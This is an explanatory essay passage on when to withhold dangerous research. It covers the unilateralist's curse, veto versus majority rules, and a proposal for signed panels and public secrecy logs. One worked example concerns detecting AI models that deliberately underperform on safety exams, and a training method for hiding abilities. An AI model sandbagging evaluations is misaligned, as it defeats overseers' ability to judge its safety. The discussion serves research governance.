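In the general version, each team's estimate is the true value of publishing, V, plus a random error. F(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. If V is negative, a team wrongly sees a benefit with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N teams does so with probability 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true harm equals one standard deviation, four teams are enough to raise the chance of publication to about 50%. Teams will seldom misjudge an obvious catastrophe, so the unilateralist's curse mainly affects closer calls.

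The figure of 41 per cent also assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading article, they would tend to make the same mistake. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would stay at 10 per cent, however many teams there were.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. One is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often helps, but the teams may not know of one another, and they may disagree about whether to share the evidence.

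A team can also allow for the curse on its own by asking what it would believe if every other team had decided not to publish. Suppose teams score the net benefit of a publication, their scores are typically off by 10 points, and the true values vary by the same amount. If only one team could publish, it should do so if its score is above zero. If two teams could, each should publish only if its score is above about 5, and if four could, only if its score is above 10.

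The third remedy is to defer to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A team can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how the vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

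### When one objection is enough

Giving more reviewers a veto also makes it more likely that a useful paper will be blocked by mistake. If five reviewers each have a veto and an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a useful paper dangerous, the paper has a 41 per cent chance of being blocked. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

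The choice of rule matters a great deal if reviewers make both kinds of mistake 10 per cent of the time:

| Rule for five reviewers | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of suppressing a useful paper |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| One, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority voting looks excellent here because the mistakes are independent. Five reviewers who trained together and read the same reports would do worse.

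A cautious researcher may face vetoes from an employer, a funder, a journal and perhaps a government, while a reckless one can put the same result online without asking anybody. Adding another reviewer with a veto therefore makes it more likely that careful researchers will be wrongly kept from publishing, and it doesn't stop reckless ones.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the Pentagon Papers as an objection to their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this point and says that the historical record does not support the case for conformity.

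Bostrom and colleagues concede only that it is unclear whether conformity would have done more good than harm, and they suspect that people remember mavericks who were right more than those who were wrong. They add that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported Ellsberg. The example also has limited relevance to dangerous methods, because voters needed the Pentagon Papers to judge their government but rarely need a working method to judge a policy.

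#### Which mistake can be undone?

People who withhold a method can usually publish it later, but they can't undo its publication. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but he could not take back what he had disclosed.

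Withholding information is only partly reversible, though. A late warning can't help people who have already been attacked, and a weak design may have spread widely by then. If the person who found the door-lock flaw waits while builders fit the lock in another ten million flats, the repair will cost far more. Someone also has to remember to reconsider the decision, which is unlikely if nobody outside the original group knows about it, so the case for waiting is much stronger with a review date.

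### Who could decide?

Six kinds of people or organisations could make the decision:

| Decider | What it knows | What it stands to gain | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder | The result, and how hard it was to get | Credit and funding from publishing, or a lead over rivals from silence | An employer, funder or court, though often too late |
| A peer group | The science, and what other teams are close to finding | Members' own reputations and projects | Anyone who ignores it |
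| A journal | The full paper and the referees' opinions | Readers and prestige from publishing, or less controversy from refusing | Authors who publish elsewhere |
| The affected company | How the product works and how long a fix would take | Lower costs and less embarrassment from delay | A finder who publishes at a deadline, or a regulator |
| A government | Secret intelligence about possible attackers | National security, but also freedom from criticism | Courts, legislators and publishers abroad |
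| An independent panel | Whatever the others show it | Little from either answer, unless one side pays or appoints it | Depends on its rules |

The company usually knows the most about the fix and gains the most from delay. Coordinated disclosure handles this conflict of interest fairly well, because the company can explain how much time it needs while the finder can still publish. The finder's interest is less predictable. Most researchers want credit, but one who hopes to sell a product based on the result may prefer secrecy.

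A government may know that a particular group is looking for a particular method, and no journal could find that out. But a government's power ends at its border. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if researchers everywhere follow national law, the most permissive country may decide for the world.

A vote among the people able to publish has a different bias, because researchers who thought the work too dangerous may never have started it and so would have no vote. Including everyone the decision could affect would be fairer, but informing millions of voters about the secret would almost certainly expose it.

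For most findings, the finder and whoever can fix the problem can decide between themselves, as long as they agree on a deadline. Panels are too slow to review every finding. If three people each spent an hour on every one of the 7,349 entries that Anthropic's ledger of software flaws held in November, the work would take about 22,000 hours in total. A panel is worth the trouble when nobody can fix the weakness, or when the person asking for secrecy also profits from the secrecy.

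The panel's power matters as much as its expertise. Under RAND's framework, outside experts only advise the managers, and the records stay inside the organisation, though Atanda and colleagues suggest publishing statistics or anonymous summaries. These could show outsiders how often RAND withholds something, but would not let them challenge a particular decision.

### A named panel and a public log

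*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, would make public each decision to withhold information. A panel would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. Its members would complete and sign a five-part form, and any missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

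Suppose a university team invents a test that detects whether an AI model is deliberately doing badly on a safety exam. To develop the test, the team trained several models to hide their abilities. Evaluators want the test, but a dishonest developer could use the training method to get a dangerous model through an exam. The panel might complete the form like this:

| Part of the form | The panel's answer |
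|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, and how? | A developer that wants a dangerous model to pass |
| How likely is misuse, and how much harm could it do? | Unlikely this year, but serious if governments rely on the exam |
| What would reduce the danger? | Publishing the test but giving the training method only to vetted evaluators |
| How much will the team disclose? | Controlled access to the training method |
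| When will a panel look at this again? | 1 June 2027, or sooner if exams can reliably catch the trick |

A public log would then state what kind of material the team is withholding, the basic reason, who can access the material, the level of disclosure, the review date and the panel members' names. It would not include the material itself. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members, or a failure to end the restriction after the review date. A new panel would hear the challenge, and at least half of its members would have had no part in the first decision.

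The arrangement works quite well here. Evaluators get the test immediately. A rival who suspects the team of protecting its lead knows that something is missing, who approved the omission and when to ask again. Under an informal arrangement, the rival might never have learned that the method existed.

But the panel meets only when somebody wants to withhold something. If the team had seen no danger in its training method, it could have published everything without asking anyone. The proposal therefore protects against needless secrecy much better than against the unilateralist's curse.

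The proposal also has no rule for disagreements among the members. If a restriction needs every signature, one mistaken member can force the release of something harmful. If each of the three members has a 10 per cent chance of making that mistake, the risk is 27 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent under a majority vote. The lead researcher votes on the secrecy of their own work, so a majority vote also depends heavily on how independent the other two are. Navaie does not say who should appoint them.

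The log creates some risk of its own. A dishonest developer who reads the entry "method for hiding a model's abilities" learns that such a method exists and who has seen it. Gidney worried that criminals or governments might use threats to get Google's quantum circuits, and named panel members could face the same danger. A vaguer entry would be safer, but it would give challengers less information. They can read the basic reason for a restriction but not the material itself, so they may struggle to show that the restriction is too broad.

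Review dates are also weaker than deadlines. A panel has to reconsider the restriction on 1 June 2027, but can renew it as often as it likes. Automatic release would put more pressure on the panel, but dangerous information could then come out because the panel missed a meeting. A reasonable compromise would be to require a panel with mostly new members for every renewal.

A company's own safety team can replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but the company must still include a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe. Research used to justify releasing a model would need a standing committee that keeps minutes.

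All of this takes time, and Navaie admits that a laboratory that adopts the rules may fall behind competitors that don't. Navaie therefore proposes that conferences, funders and regulators impose the rules. Qualified reviewers may also be scarce. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie did all the scoring, but a field with so little outside checking would probably struggle to staff many panels.

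Nobody has yet tried the whole scheme, and Navaie says it is not "a validated intervention". One planned test would have a conference, funder or laboratory apply the rules to some projects and compare those with projects under existing norms. To learn whether the panels make good decisions about secrecy, the organisers would also need to record how many restrictions ended on time, how many challenges succeeded, and how often somebody else published the withheld material first.
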